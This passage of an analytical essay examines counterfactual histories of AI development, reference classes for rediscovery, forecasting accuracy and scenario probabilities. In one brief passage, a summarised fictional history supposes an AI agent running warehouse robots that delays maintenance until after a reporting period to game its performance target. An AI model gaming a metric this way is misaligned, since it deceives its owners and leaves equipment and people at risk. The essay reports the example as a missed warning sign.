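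- Divide the past total by ten. Effective compute then drops tenfold overnight, although the company still has its best model.
- Leave the past total alone and reduce only new computation. Progress then slows by about half or less, because each new algorithm improves all earlier training runs at no cost.

Neither is realistic, so the essay counts each unit of computation at the efficiency software had when the company used it. In the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how fast AI would advance as it takes over AI research, this version slows progress by a factor of about 6 (80% interval 3.5 to 8). The result depends mostly on how fast software is improving today. If better software is extremely hard to find, the slowdown approaches the full factor of 10. Another important input, the effect of experimental computation on software progress, comes from a poll of AI researchers.

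The factor of 6 compares two companies whose computation stays frozen, one at its current level and one at a tenth of that. Both keep advancing because their software keeps improving. But in Whitfill and colleagues' equation, a freeze stops total computation from growing, and the time horizon eventually stops growing too. The two models therefore differ on whether a cap on computation would stop AI progress or only slow it, largely because of their different assumptions about research on a fixed stock of hardware.

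## How have people weighed alternative AI histories?

Most people who imagine a different past for AI tell a story rather than use equations like these, and any probability they give rests on judgement. Historians disagree about whether the exercise is worthwhile. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, contrasts E. H. Carr, who dismissed counterfactuals as a parlour game, with the economic historian Robert Fogel, who thought that every causal claim about history contains one. Fogel's point applies to AI too, since anyone who says that OpenAI started the chatbot boom implies that without OpenAI the boom would have come later or not at all.

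### Five steps from a fork to a probability

The usual procedure has five steps, although few authors write them all out:

1. Choose a divergence point, such as the founders of OpenAI failing to agree in 2015.
2. Name who or what would have filled the gap.
3. Estimate how much later they would have done it.
4. Follow the consequences of the delay.
5. Turn the result into a probability or a range of dates.

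The second step often determines the answer. For illustration, suppose an analyst gives each of four other laboratories a 20% chance of releasing a public chatbot by the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT. If the laboratories decide independently, the chance that at least one releases a chatbot by then is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

Laboratories' decisions are not fully independent, because they read the same papers and fear the same bad publicity. Suppose there are four laboratories and a 50% chance that the whole field thinks chatbots are a bad idea and nobody releases one. Otherwise, each laboratory independently has a 40% chance of releasing one. Each still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one releases a chatbot falls from 59% under full independence to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or 44%. With ten laboratories, the independent estimate rises to 89%, while the other can never exceed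 50%. Having many rivals therefore makes a release very likely only if they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

The fourth step quickly becomes unreliable. In a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, Tetlock found superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants 80 days ahead. In his earlier tournaments, hardly anyone did much better than chance on questions about events five years away. Someone who traces an imagined history from 2015 to 2028 can use some facts that the change could not have affected, but most of the work is still forecasting over 13 years.

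### A quiet history of AI

A fictional history posted to an online forum in October 2025 takes these steps in some detail but doesn't give a probability. Its author was answering people who blame the AI-risk movement for starting the race to build advanced AI. Prominent figures in that movement include Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the imagined world, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the people who, in reality, went on to lead DeepMind and OpenAI. Those two companies and Anthropic don't exist, and nobody takes human-level AI seriously outside science fiction.

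In this alternative history, AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the present boom in 2012, and the transformer still appear. But companies buy the chips for large networks years later than they actually did, and nobody talks about making language models bigger. In 2021, cloud providers quietly start selling weak language models as one more business service. Training runs don't reach the scale of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, until 2025, and models as big as GPT-4 follow in 2026.

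Growth then becomes very fast, because computing power has become much cheaper and companies that finally notice the benefits of scale can catch up within a couple of years. By 2028 this world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman at around the date in its title. It is also less prepared, because companies have treated each failure as a fault to patch. When an AI agent running a fleet of warehouse robots delays maintenance until just after the end of a reporting period, its owners blame a badly chosen performance target and don't recognize a warning of a deeper problem.

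The author concludes that without the movement, AI would have started later, advanced faster and had fewer safeguards. The author says the story isn't evidence. It is meant to caution against the more common, equally fictional assumption that the movement's absence would have left more time for safety.

### Three years behind or six months?

One reader of the story expected a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement to look much more like ours. Different people and companies would lead, less work would be done on safety, and progress would be perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. The reader pointed out that interest in thinking machines didn't depend on the movement. Philosophy courses taught the Turing test, the chess computer Deep Blue was a major cultural event, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were already predicting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky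 introduced some founders to investors, but the reader thought others would have made similar introductions a little later.

The two estimates are furthest apart for the middle of the period. In the story, models in 2025 are about three years behind ours in scale, while the reader thinks they would be a year behind at most. By 2028 there may be little difference, because the story's delay shrinks as companies catch up. In both accounts, there would have been less work on safety.

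The disagreement is partly about what the counterfactual changes. The reader removes two thinkers and lets other organisations take the place of DeepMind and OpenAI, while the author also removes the organisations and the ambition that drove them. Another reader noted that such a history might need more than one divergence point. For example, the story includes a deal during the pandemic that lets several companies use chipmaking technology that in our world belongs to the Dutch firm ASML. The deal makes chips plentiful in time for the rapid growth, but has no obvious connection with Yudkowsky. If the deal had a probability of, say, 10%, and rapid growth required it, the story's ending could be at most 10% likely.

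The reader and the author disagree more substantially about whether rivals would have made the same mistake. The reader imagines many people pursuing similar opportunities, so somebody would soon have tried large language models. The author imagines an industry with shared blind spots, and doubts that Microsoft or Facebook, given their goals, would have focused on language models. A third participant suggests that a maker of companion chatbots, such as Replika, might have built them instead, because users would want companions clever enough to check homework.

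They also disagree about how much excitement leads to investment. The author points out that solar power languished for a couple of decades although the technology was available. This shows that a long delay is possible, but solar power had cheap competitors, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for language models.

The rapid growth at the end also depends on a steep fall in costs that is hard to explain. In the story, a model as big as GPT-4 costs several million dollars in 2026, instead of $100 million or more in 2022. For a 20-fold drop in four years, the cost would have to halve about every 11 months. Cheaper chips alone probably wouldn't achieve that, so much of the saving would have to come from better algorithms, in a field that had paid little attention to large models.

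Internal plans and budgets from Google, Microsoft and Facebook before 2020 could help settle some of this, since they would show whether anyone there was already arguing for much larger models.

Tetlock found a similar pattern in politics when he asked experts in the early 1990s whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to think it would have, and liberals tended to disagree. The answers followed ideology so closely that the question could have been used to measure political views. But both sides agreed that Reagan could easily have died when a gunman shot him in 1981, and disagreed only about what would have followed. Similarly, most people would probably accept that OpenAI might never have existed, but their opinions about AI risk may influence what they think would have happened without it.

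### Is the path already fixed?

Some people think that removing any one company would make very little difference. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever choices people make now.

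The three founded Mechanize, a company that makes training environments and data for AI, and the essay ends by advertising jobs there. In its launch statement, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, the company gives its aim as "the full automation of the economy". The three are experienced analysts of AI progress who, according to Fortune, came from the research organisation Epoch AI. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

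In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies to the view that technology's course is inevitable by comparing it to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Drago thinks that people can choose which technologies to develop first, and that believing in inevitability gives those who speed up harmful ones a convenient excuse. He co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, and wants talented engineers to build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.

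The dispute combines three questions: whether a technology arrives at all, when it arrives and what form it takes.

Barnett and colleagues are most persuasive on whether a technology gets developed at all. Inventors often reach the same idea independently. In 1876, for example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Bans also tend to fail when the banned technology has no substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many of them still built nuclear weapons. American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues explain the apparent counterexample of human cloning by arguing that it would take decades to bring any advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

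Drago answers that the Aztecs made wheeled toys but never wheeled carts, even though they had goods to move and people who could push carts. He also objects that the inevitability thesis can't be proved wrong. If a technology doesn't appear, defenders of the thesis can always say that it offered no decisive advantage or that not enough time has passed. This criticism seems fair. To make the thesis testable, its defenders would have to say in advance which technologies are decisive and how long a delay would count against the thesis.

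Barnett and colleagues concede that people can delay a technology but argue that delays are usually short. As evidence, they estimate that enough computing power for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. But that two-year gap occurred with OpenAI in existence, so it can't show how long the gap would have been without OpenAI.

Drago argues that three choices sped up AI development: Google published the transformer although secrecy would have been more profitable, donors funded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there didn't expect it to succeed. He concludes that general intelligence is now decades closer, citing a tenfold fall since 2020 in experts' estimates of the time remaining. This doesn't follow, because experts would also have cut their estimates if they had learned that AI was easier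 to build than they had thought, which could be true even if none of the three choices mattered.

The evidence for a fixed path is weakest on the question of what form a technology takes. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes the use of electric motors in household refrigerators to the electricity industry's influence, since gas-burning refrigerators were also possible. Barnett and colleagues point to similarities between Aztec and Spanish cities, and between the eyes of octopuses and people, as signs that there is often only one efficient solution. Drago replies that evolution has produced many different ways to survive.

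The main disagreement about the form of AI is whether it will assist workers or replace them. Barnett and colleagues think it will replace them because a company can make a thousand cleaning robots and clean a thousand rooms without any human workers. Drago thinks timing could affect the result, because people who still earn wages can pay for tools that keep them employed, but that market shrinks as machines replace them. *Human agency at stake*, an essay in the same debate, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits human agency.

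A policymaker could accept most of the argument about whether AI will arrive and still have a lot to decide. A five-year delay, or a different balance between AI that assists people and AI that replaces them, would matter a great deal to the people living through it.

### How detail changes a probability

Experts also differ in how willing they are to imagine alternatives. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, which Tetlock published in 2001 with the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, examined this among professional observers of world politics. Those who believed in general laws of history and who liked to have questions settled were more likely to reject the idea that events had nearly turned out differently.

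The experiments tested what happens when people do think about the alternatives. In one, experts went through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 date by date, estimating how probable a peaceful ending had become and how probable a more violent one still was. Some first had to divide the violent endings into more specific ones, such as local fighting, fighting that spread beyond the Caribbean, and nuclear war. Those experts gave violent endings a higher total probability than the other experts did, and their probabilities for all possible endings tended to add up to more than 100%.

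The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that, without OpenAI, no public chatbot would have appeared by 2025. She is then asked separately about four main reasons for such a delay, and gives each 15%: Google's caution, a scandal, a loss of investors and a failure to see the demand. Her total for a delay is now 60%, but she still thinks there is a 70% chance of no delay, so her probabilities add up to 130%. Scaling them down in proportion to total 100% gives a 46% chance of a delay, up from her original 30%.

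Her original 30% was not necessarily better than 46%, because she may have overlooked real possibilities until someone described them. But if she keeps inventing alternatives and never checks the total, she will end up believing too many of them. Tetlock treats consistent probabilities as necessary for accuracy but not sufficient. The political scientist Robert Axelrod questioned whether they are necessary, because a forecaster with inconsistent probabilities could still be fairly good.

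A long story can be improbable even when each step in it is likely. If it contains ten developments, each 80% probable given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 11%. Details like the warehouse robots make the quiet history easier to picture but less likely to be exactly right.

### Hindsight and near misses

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once we know how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. When Tetlock asked experts to recall their own forecasts, many remembered giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than they actually had, according to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book of the same name.

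Tetlock divided his experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones. Foxes were less prone to hindsight bias. When events contradicted their expectations, foxes changed their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, while hedgehogs changed theirs by only 19% of that amount. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their probabilities in the wrong direction.

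Hindsight bias is easy to confuse with a legitimate use of hindsight. In the earlier illustrative example, the forecaster was right to raise her credence that the transformer idea was close at hand from 60% to 87% after seeing later events. She would be wrong, though, to remember being 87% sure in January 2017. If she then updated on the same events again, she would reach 97%. The best protection is a forecast she wrote down at the time.

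People whose forecasts fail often defend themselves with a counterfactual. In 1988 Tetlock asked specialists on the Soviet Union whether it would still exist in 1993. *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* reports that experts who were at least 80% certain of their forecasts were right only 45% of the time overall. Many who were wrong said they had almost been right, for example because the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved communism. Experts who had been right very rarely conceded that they had almost been wrong.

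A near miss can be real, and a forecaster who gives events an 80% chance should expect to be wrong about one in five of them. The near-miss defence is suspect because people use it so selectively. If the coup nearly saved the Soviet Union, those who predicted its collapse were partly lucky and should lose some credit, just as those who predicted its survival should regain some. Someone who says that AI would have stalled "if OpenAI had waited another year" should be equally willing to consider small changes that would have sped it up.

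### Six criteria and a problem with one of them

In 1996 Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for a good counterfactual. The quiet history meets some of them better than others.

| Criterion | What it requires | The quiet history |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A definite antecedent and outcome | Clear about which companies are missing, vaguer about what "caught up" means |
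| Logical consistency | Assumptions that fit together | Doubtful, because large models become cheap while few people work on them |
| Minimal rewrite | As few changes to known history as possible | Weak, because several companies vanish and ASML shares its technology |
| Fit with theory | Causal links that agree with well-supported theories | Mixed, because the profit motive could also have led companies to scale sooner |
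| Fit with statistics | Causal links that agree with known frequencies | Weak, because solar power is one case and not a frequency |
| Projectability | Causal links with consequences we can check in the actual world | Promising, because company records could show how much interest in scale there was |

The minimal-rewrite rule, which resembles David Lewis's inconspicuous fork, favours histories that change little, because more of what we know about actual history still applies to them. For example, it would rank a history in which one meeting goes badly and OpenAI never forms above one in which nobody ever worries about AI.

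But the rule is biased towards causes that a small change can remove. An accident can remove a person, a meeting or a paper, whereas it would take a large rewrite to stop chips from getting cheaper for 20 years. A historian who considers only small rewrites will keep finding that individuals mattered, and will never test whether cheap computing mattered more. Lebow has also argued that causes are too interdependent for such precise changes. If OpenAI had never existed, its donors would have had money to spend on other projects, and Google would have faced different competition. Even a small rewrite soon becomes a large one, and historians can't tell from the rule which of the further changes to include.

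## What can reference classes support?

Solar power's slow start is a single case, and we need many cases to calculate a frequency. To estimate the probability that somebody else would soon have invented the transformer, we could collect similar past inventions, find the share that had a second inventor within a few years, and use that share as the probability. Philosophers call such a collection a reference class.

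The reference class problem arises because every event belongs to many classes, which can have different frequencies. The transformer paper was a machine learning paper, an improvement in machine translation, a product of Google's researchers and one of the most influential ideas of its decade. Suppose a second group finds the same thing within three years for 5% of machine learning papers, 40% of improvements in translation and 80% of a decade's most influential ideas. All three frequencies could be accurate, and we could not determine which one to use by counting more cases.

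The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That helps when one class lies inside another, so a frequency for translation papers would override one for papers in general. But translation papers and Google papers overlap, and neither class contains the other. Papers in both form a narrower class with fewer cases, and if we keep narrowing, the class will eventually contain only the transformer paper.

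### A problem for every kind of probability

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that this problem, usually treated as an objection to frequentism (the view that probabilities are frequencies), has versions that affect the other main interpretations of probability. If a probability is a share of equally likely possibilities, it depends on how we divide them. If it measures how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, it depends on which evidence we include and how we describe it. If it is a physical tendency, we have to specify which features of 2017 belong to the situation that has the tendency. A person who wants her credence to follow the frequencies has to choose which class's frequency to use.

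She could avoid the choice by accepting any credences that are consistent with one another, but then a 10% credence in early rediscovery would be as acceptable as a 90% credence, and neither would give anyone else a reason to agree. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that calling probabilities credences therefore doesn't solve the problem. We still have to determine which objective considerations ought to constrain the credences.

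Causation is one candidate for justifying a reference class. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the reference class problem with an approach based on Judea Pearl's work on causality. On a causal view, a class is better justified if its members share the mechanism that produces the outcome. Rediscovery depends on how many capable groups are searching, whether they have the tools, and whether they can see that the result would be worth having. "Problems that many well-equipped groups are working on" is therefore a better class for the transformer than "Google papers".

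This reply is convincing up to a point. But to apply it, we need to know how many groups were close to the idea in 2017, and we would want that evidence even without a reference class. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions, but they can't solve it for an individual case. They can therefore help an insurer with thousands of customers, but they can't settle the question for a historian studying only the transformer.

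### How often do two people find the same thing?

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time. It concludes that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Critics attacked the list for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. The sociologist Robert Merton later assembled 264 cases, and argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators focus on the problem. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton then gathered 1,434 cases.

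These lists prove that independent discovery happens, but they don't give a rate because nobody counted the inventions with only one inventor. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to do better:

- Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 scientists in 1966. Although 63% had lost a race to publish at least once in their careers, only 1.2% had already lost one on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%.
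- Hill and Stein used a database in which structural biologists deposit almost every protein structure before publication. From 1999 to 2017, more than one team independently worked on the same or a closely related structure for 2.9% of proteins.
- Painter and colleagues tracked 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine. More than one paper introduced the term in the same year in 5.6% of cases, which include authors who repeated themselves.
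- Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 rulings on whether two American patent applicants had made the same invention. Clancy compares this with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives 0.02%.

For *Idea Twins*, Michaël Bikard, a professor of strategy, instead found pairs by looking for papers that later authors repeatedly cite side by side, as if they shared credit for a discovery. He found 10,927 pairs in the medical literature, but this method can't give a reliable rate because it only detects papers with enough citations.

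Two papers that look convincingly like simultaneous discoveries may still not be independent. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classified 64 of 80 annotated papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those cases the same authors had published twice.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) make the boldest claim, that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. They took 12,564 influential papers and treated two as versions of the same breakthrough if both displaced the same earlier paper, meaning that later authors cited the new work without citing the old. For example, papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel.

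That conclusion seems too strong. Two papers can displace the same predecessor with different ideas, and the measure of displacement also gives wrong results for some genuine pairs of simultaneous discoveries. Physics World reports that the measure ranked the two 1974 papers announcing the J/ψ meson, a subatomic particle, among the least disruptive 1% because the two groups cited each other. Li and colleagues also say that funding and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen, and the argument about the transformer is mostly about timing.

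### Ideas that nobody found

The most serious gap in all these samples is that they leave out ideas that nobody has found. Merton and Simonton's statistical model seems to offer a way to estimate how many there are. If discoverers work independently and each idea has m discoverers on average, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution:

probability of exactly k discoverers = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

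If the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, we could choose the m that best fits the counts of ideas with one, two and three discoverers, and then calculate the share with none, which is e^(−m). If m were 1, for example, 37% of possible ideas would have no discoverer, 37% would have one, and 26% would have two or more.

But Li and colleagues found that the model doesn't fit Merton's list, Simonton's list or the protein data. A few ideas have far more discoverers than it predicts, which suggests that m varies a lot between ideas. Suppose, again for illustration, that one idea in ten has 5.5 discoverers on average and the rest have 0.5. The overall average is still 1, but now nobody finds 55% of the ideas. We can't determine which mixture is right from the historical record, because it contains no ideas with zero discoverers. Nearly all famous breakthroughs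 could have had a second potential discoverer even if most possible ideas had none.

### From a yearly rate to a probability

Suppose that rediscovery is equally likely at every moment, at a rate of r per year. If we divide t years into n short intervals, the chance of rediscovery in each is about rt/n. The chance that all n pass without one is (1 − rt/n)^n, which approaches exp(−rt) as the intervals get shorter. Therefore:

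probability of rediscovery within t years = 1 − exp(−rt)

The average wait is 1/r years. The first row of the table uses the rate for ordinary academic work and assumes a project lasts one year. The second uses 10% a year, the chance Clancy supposes for important ideas. The last two rates are illustrative.

| Reference class | Rate r | Average wait | Rediscovery within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
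| Ordinary academic papers | 0.025 | 40 years | 7% |
| Important ideas | 0.105 | 9.5 years | 27% |
| Problems that several groups are working on | 0.2 | 5 years | 45% |
| Races between many groups | 0.5 | 2 years | 78% |

Rediscovery three years after the transformer paper would have come in mid-2020, leaving two and a half years to build a chatbot by the end of 2022. Whether rediscovery that early was likely or very unlikely depends on the reference class.

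Clancy gives good reasons to think that important ideas have higher rates of independent discovery. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins with several independent discoverers also led to papers with more citations, 26 over five years compared with 17. But he thinks this redundancy protects only ideas whose importance people can see in advance. Hardly anyone may have been looking for an idea that turns out to matter later.

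The transformer could be classed as an improvement in translation or as one of the most influential ideas of the decade. Better machine translation was obviously valuable in 2017, so many people had a reason to look for it, but few could have foreseen that the same design would power ChatGPT. Classing the transformer by its later influence therefore uses information that its potential rediscoverers didn't have. "Improvements in translation" is the fairer class, although it is still unclear how many people in that field would have dropped the LSTM.

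### Parallel discoveries in machine learning

Direct evidence from AI is scarce. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Of 483,809 pairs of papers, 162 were candidates for simultaneous discovery, and in only 4 of those were both papers on the same topic. Huang's citation network included only links between ICLR papers, so it missed rivals who published elsewhere.

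Huang suggests that preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, may explain why such pairs look rarer in AI than in physics. A group that sees a rival's preprint while finishing its own work will cite it and then look like a follower.

Once other groups read a published idea, they can no longer discover it independently, so the number of second discoveries depends on how fast news spreads. Suppose, for example, that other groups would find an idea at a rate of 0.5 a year, but read the first group's preprint a month after it appears. Only 1 − exp(−0.5/12), or 4%, of such ideas would have a second discovery, yet 78% would have had one within three years if the first group had never published. If the news instead took a year to spread, the same 4% would imply a probability of only 12% within three years. A low count of second discoveries in a field that shares its results quickly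 is therefore weak evidence against rediscovery.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the AI Scientist, an automated research system, generated hundreds of machine learning papers in a week, and that a human researcher later independently pursued and published one of its more creative ideas. This suggests that some ideas are within reach of any person or machine that knows the literature. But we can't infer from an anecdote about one idea how many of the hundreds of others someone else would have had.

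### When the rate isn't constant

Clancy warns that the rate of rediscovery may rise or fall over time. If it changes, we replace rt in the formula with the total of the rate over the period. For example, if the rate starts at 0.2 and doubles every year, the total over three years is about 2.0, and the probability of rediscovery is 87% instead of 45%. (These figures are illustrative.)

Cheaper computing could have had this effect on the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over LSTMs grew with the amount of computation, so a researcher who tried it with more computation would have seen a clearer benefit. Growing budgets would also have let more people try it.

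Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* points out that an invention can't happen until it is technically possible and has a market, so its rate before then is zero. The engineer Brian Potter tried to measure the wait after that point by asking Claude to estimate the earliest plausible dates for 166 inventions. He found that 64% appeared within 50 years of that date, according to results quoted in (Roughly) Daily. This is a useful check on claims that inventions sit undiscovered for centuries, but it relies on a language model's estimates, covers only inventions that did appear, and can't distinguish a delay of one year from a delay of ten.

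Rates can also fall as a field moves on to other things. The First World War separated scientists into two camps, and Clancy reports that citations to papers from the other side fell by 85%. The two sides' research topics moved further apart each year until the war ended, so researchers weren't simply making the same discoveries in parallel. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years stuck on a type of problem that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. Similarly, if Google had kept the transformer secret, other laboratories might have kept improving at building LSTMs and become less likely to try anything else.

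But Clancy notes that access to Soviet work after the Cold War had no clear, dramatic effect on the quality of mathematics. The most important results may already have reached the West, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them independently.

Uncertainty about the class has a similar effect to a falling rate. Someone who gives equal credence to r = 0.5 and r = 0.2 should assign a 61% probability to rediscovery within three years. If three years pass without it, the slower rate becomes more credible, and their probability for the next three years drops to 55%.

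### Would the trend survive a different history?

Forecasters often use a trend in place of a frequency. In *Non-causal models*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a test, called counterfactual resiliency, for trends that come without a causal explanation. To apply it, we try to imagine a plausible history in which the trend is the same but the outcome is different, or one in which the trend is different, and so predicts something else, but the outcome is the same. If either is easy to imagine, a model based on the trend is probably leaving out something important.

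Armstrong applied this test to a model by Robin Hanson. The model uses the timing and growth rates of past transitions, such as farming and industry, to predict another surge in growth, which Hanson thought AI or computer emulations of human brains would likely cause. Armstrong argued that better crops could have brought farming forward without making brains any easier to emulate. And if human brains had been easier to preserve and slice, emulations might have been possible by the 1970s without changing the earlier growth figures. He concluded that the model fails the test in both directions, and that Ray Kurzweil's theory of accelerating returns fails for similar reasons. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing performance, passed because he couldn't find a modest change that would clearly break it.

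One reader objected that Moore's law seems more robust only because it has about 25 data points, compared with Hanson's four. Another noted that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, so its timing may have been less accidental than Armstrong assumed. Others suggested that the end of the last ice age caused these separate inventions.

Armstrong called the test informal and subjective, and admitted that nobody really knows what causes Moore's law. The test's main weakness seems to be that a trend can look resilient just because we don't understand it. The less we know about its causes, the harder it is to think of something that would stop it.

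The test still works well on trends whose causes we partly understand. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold yearly growth in computing budgets. If history had been the same until November 2022 but OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, extrapolating the past trend would have predicted the same growth, but investors would probably have spent less. In the quiet history, where companies buy chips years late and then catch up by 2028, extrapolating from the slow early growth would have predicted 2028 budgets that were much too small. Extrapolation can therefore overestimate or underestimate budgets unless we add an explanation of why companies spend the money.

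This affects the earlier estimate that LSTMs would have needed about 3.1 years to make up a 77-fold handicap. If budgets without transformers had only doubled every year, for example, they would have needed 6.3 years.

### What a forecasting tournament found

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows that expectations about AI can be badly wrong even when the outcome is only a few years away. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been resolved.

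The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

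If we score the first three as events that happened, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.77 and the experts' is 0.50. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. However, the same advances in language models led to all four results, so they are closer to one large forecasting error than to four independent ones.

The results also don't show that reasoning from the past is a mistake. They don't show how the forecasters reached their probabilities, and across all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules based only on the past, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules benefited from the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat extending the trend.

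The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so technology does not always move faster than forecasters expect. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. A forecaster who put AI and green hydrogen in a single class of "promising technologies" would have learned very little about either.

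Trusting people with good track records does little to settle disputes over the right reference class. Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks, so the most accurate forecasters didn't share a view of the distant future that others could adopt.

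## Should scenarios of AI development carry probabilities?

If even accurate forecasters disagree about the distant future, planners have good reason to prepare for several futures. They often do this by writing scenarios, which describe possible courses of events, with or without probabilities. People can use scenarios to explore what might happen, test a plan or make a forecast, and probabilities are much more necessary for forecasting than for exploring.

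### Exploring, testing and forecasting

In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers. They differ in whether AI-automated research speeds up progress or progress levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. The scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings.

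Those two variables summarise a longer procedure, which CFG describes in a separate account of its method. CFG started with 25 factors and kept nine that mattered for decisions and were fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries agree to restrict the most powerful models. Nine yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2⁹ = 512 ways. CFG discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, sorted the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts. In the first draft, for example, the arms race always led to acute conflict. After the experts' comments, CFG added an ending in which the rivalry continues without open war.

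CFG considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but chose not to, because it wanted readers to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. CFG describes the set as "not predictive".

A policymaker can test a plan by looking for where it would fail in each scenario. Suppose a European government wants to run its public services on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In one ending of Plateau, such models are cheap, safe and widely available in 2029. In the other, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027, hackers use the altered versions, and governments ban the publication of large models. The government can learn from the second ending that it needs a fallback without knowing whether that ending has a probability of 5% or 15%, as long as the danger is worth preparing for.

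Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast. They describe "one of many possible futures", but their stated goal is predictive accuracy. They wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and began again. They drew on trends, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. They first completed an ending in which developers race, then added one with a slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Readers therefore can't infer how likely either ending is from the fact that there are two.

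Two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, were also among CFG's 20 experts, so similarities between the two projects are weaker evidence about the future than if the teams had worked separately.

### Why a detailed story is improbable

A story happens exactly as told only if every step in it happens. Its probability is therefore a product:

P(story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2) × …

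The earlier example of ten developments, each 80% probable given those before it, therefore comes to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Twenty such steps would come to about 1%. For a ten-step story to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 93%. (All these figures are illustrative.)

Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps, because ten events can each have an 80% probability on their own and still have a joint probability anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how they are related. If the automation of AI research would make most later steps nearly inevitable, those steps lower the scenario's probability only slightly. Ten steps that each have a 95% probability given the earlier ones have a joint probability of about 60%. A critic therefore can't dismiss a scenario just by counting its details, and has to ask which of them would still be in doubt if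 the earlier ones had happened.

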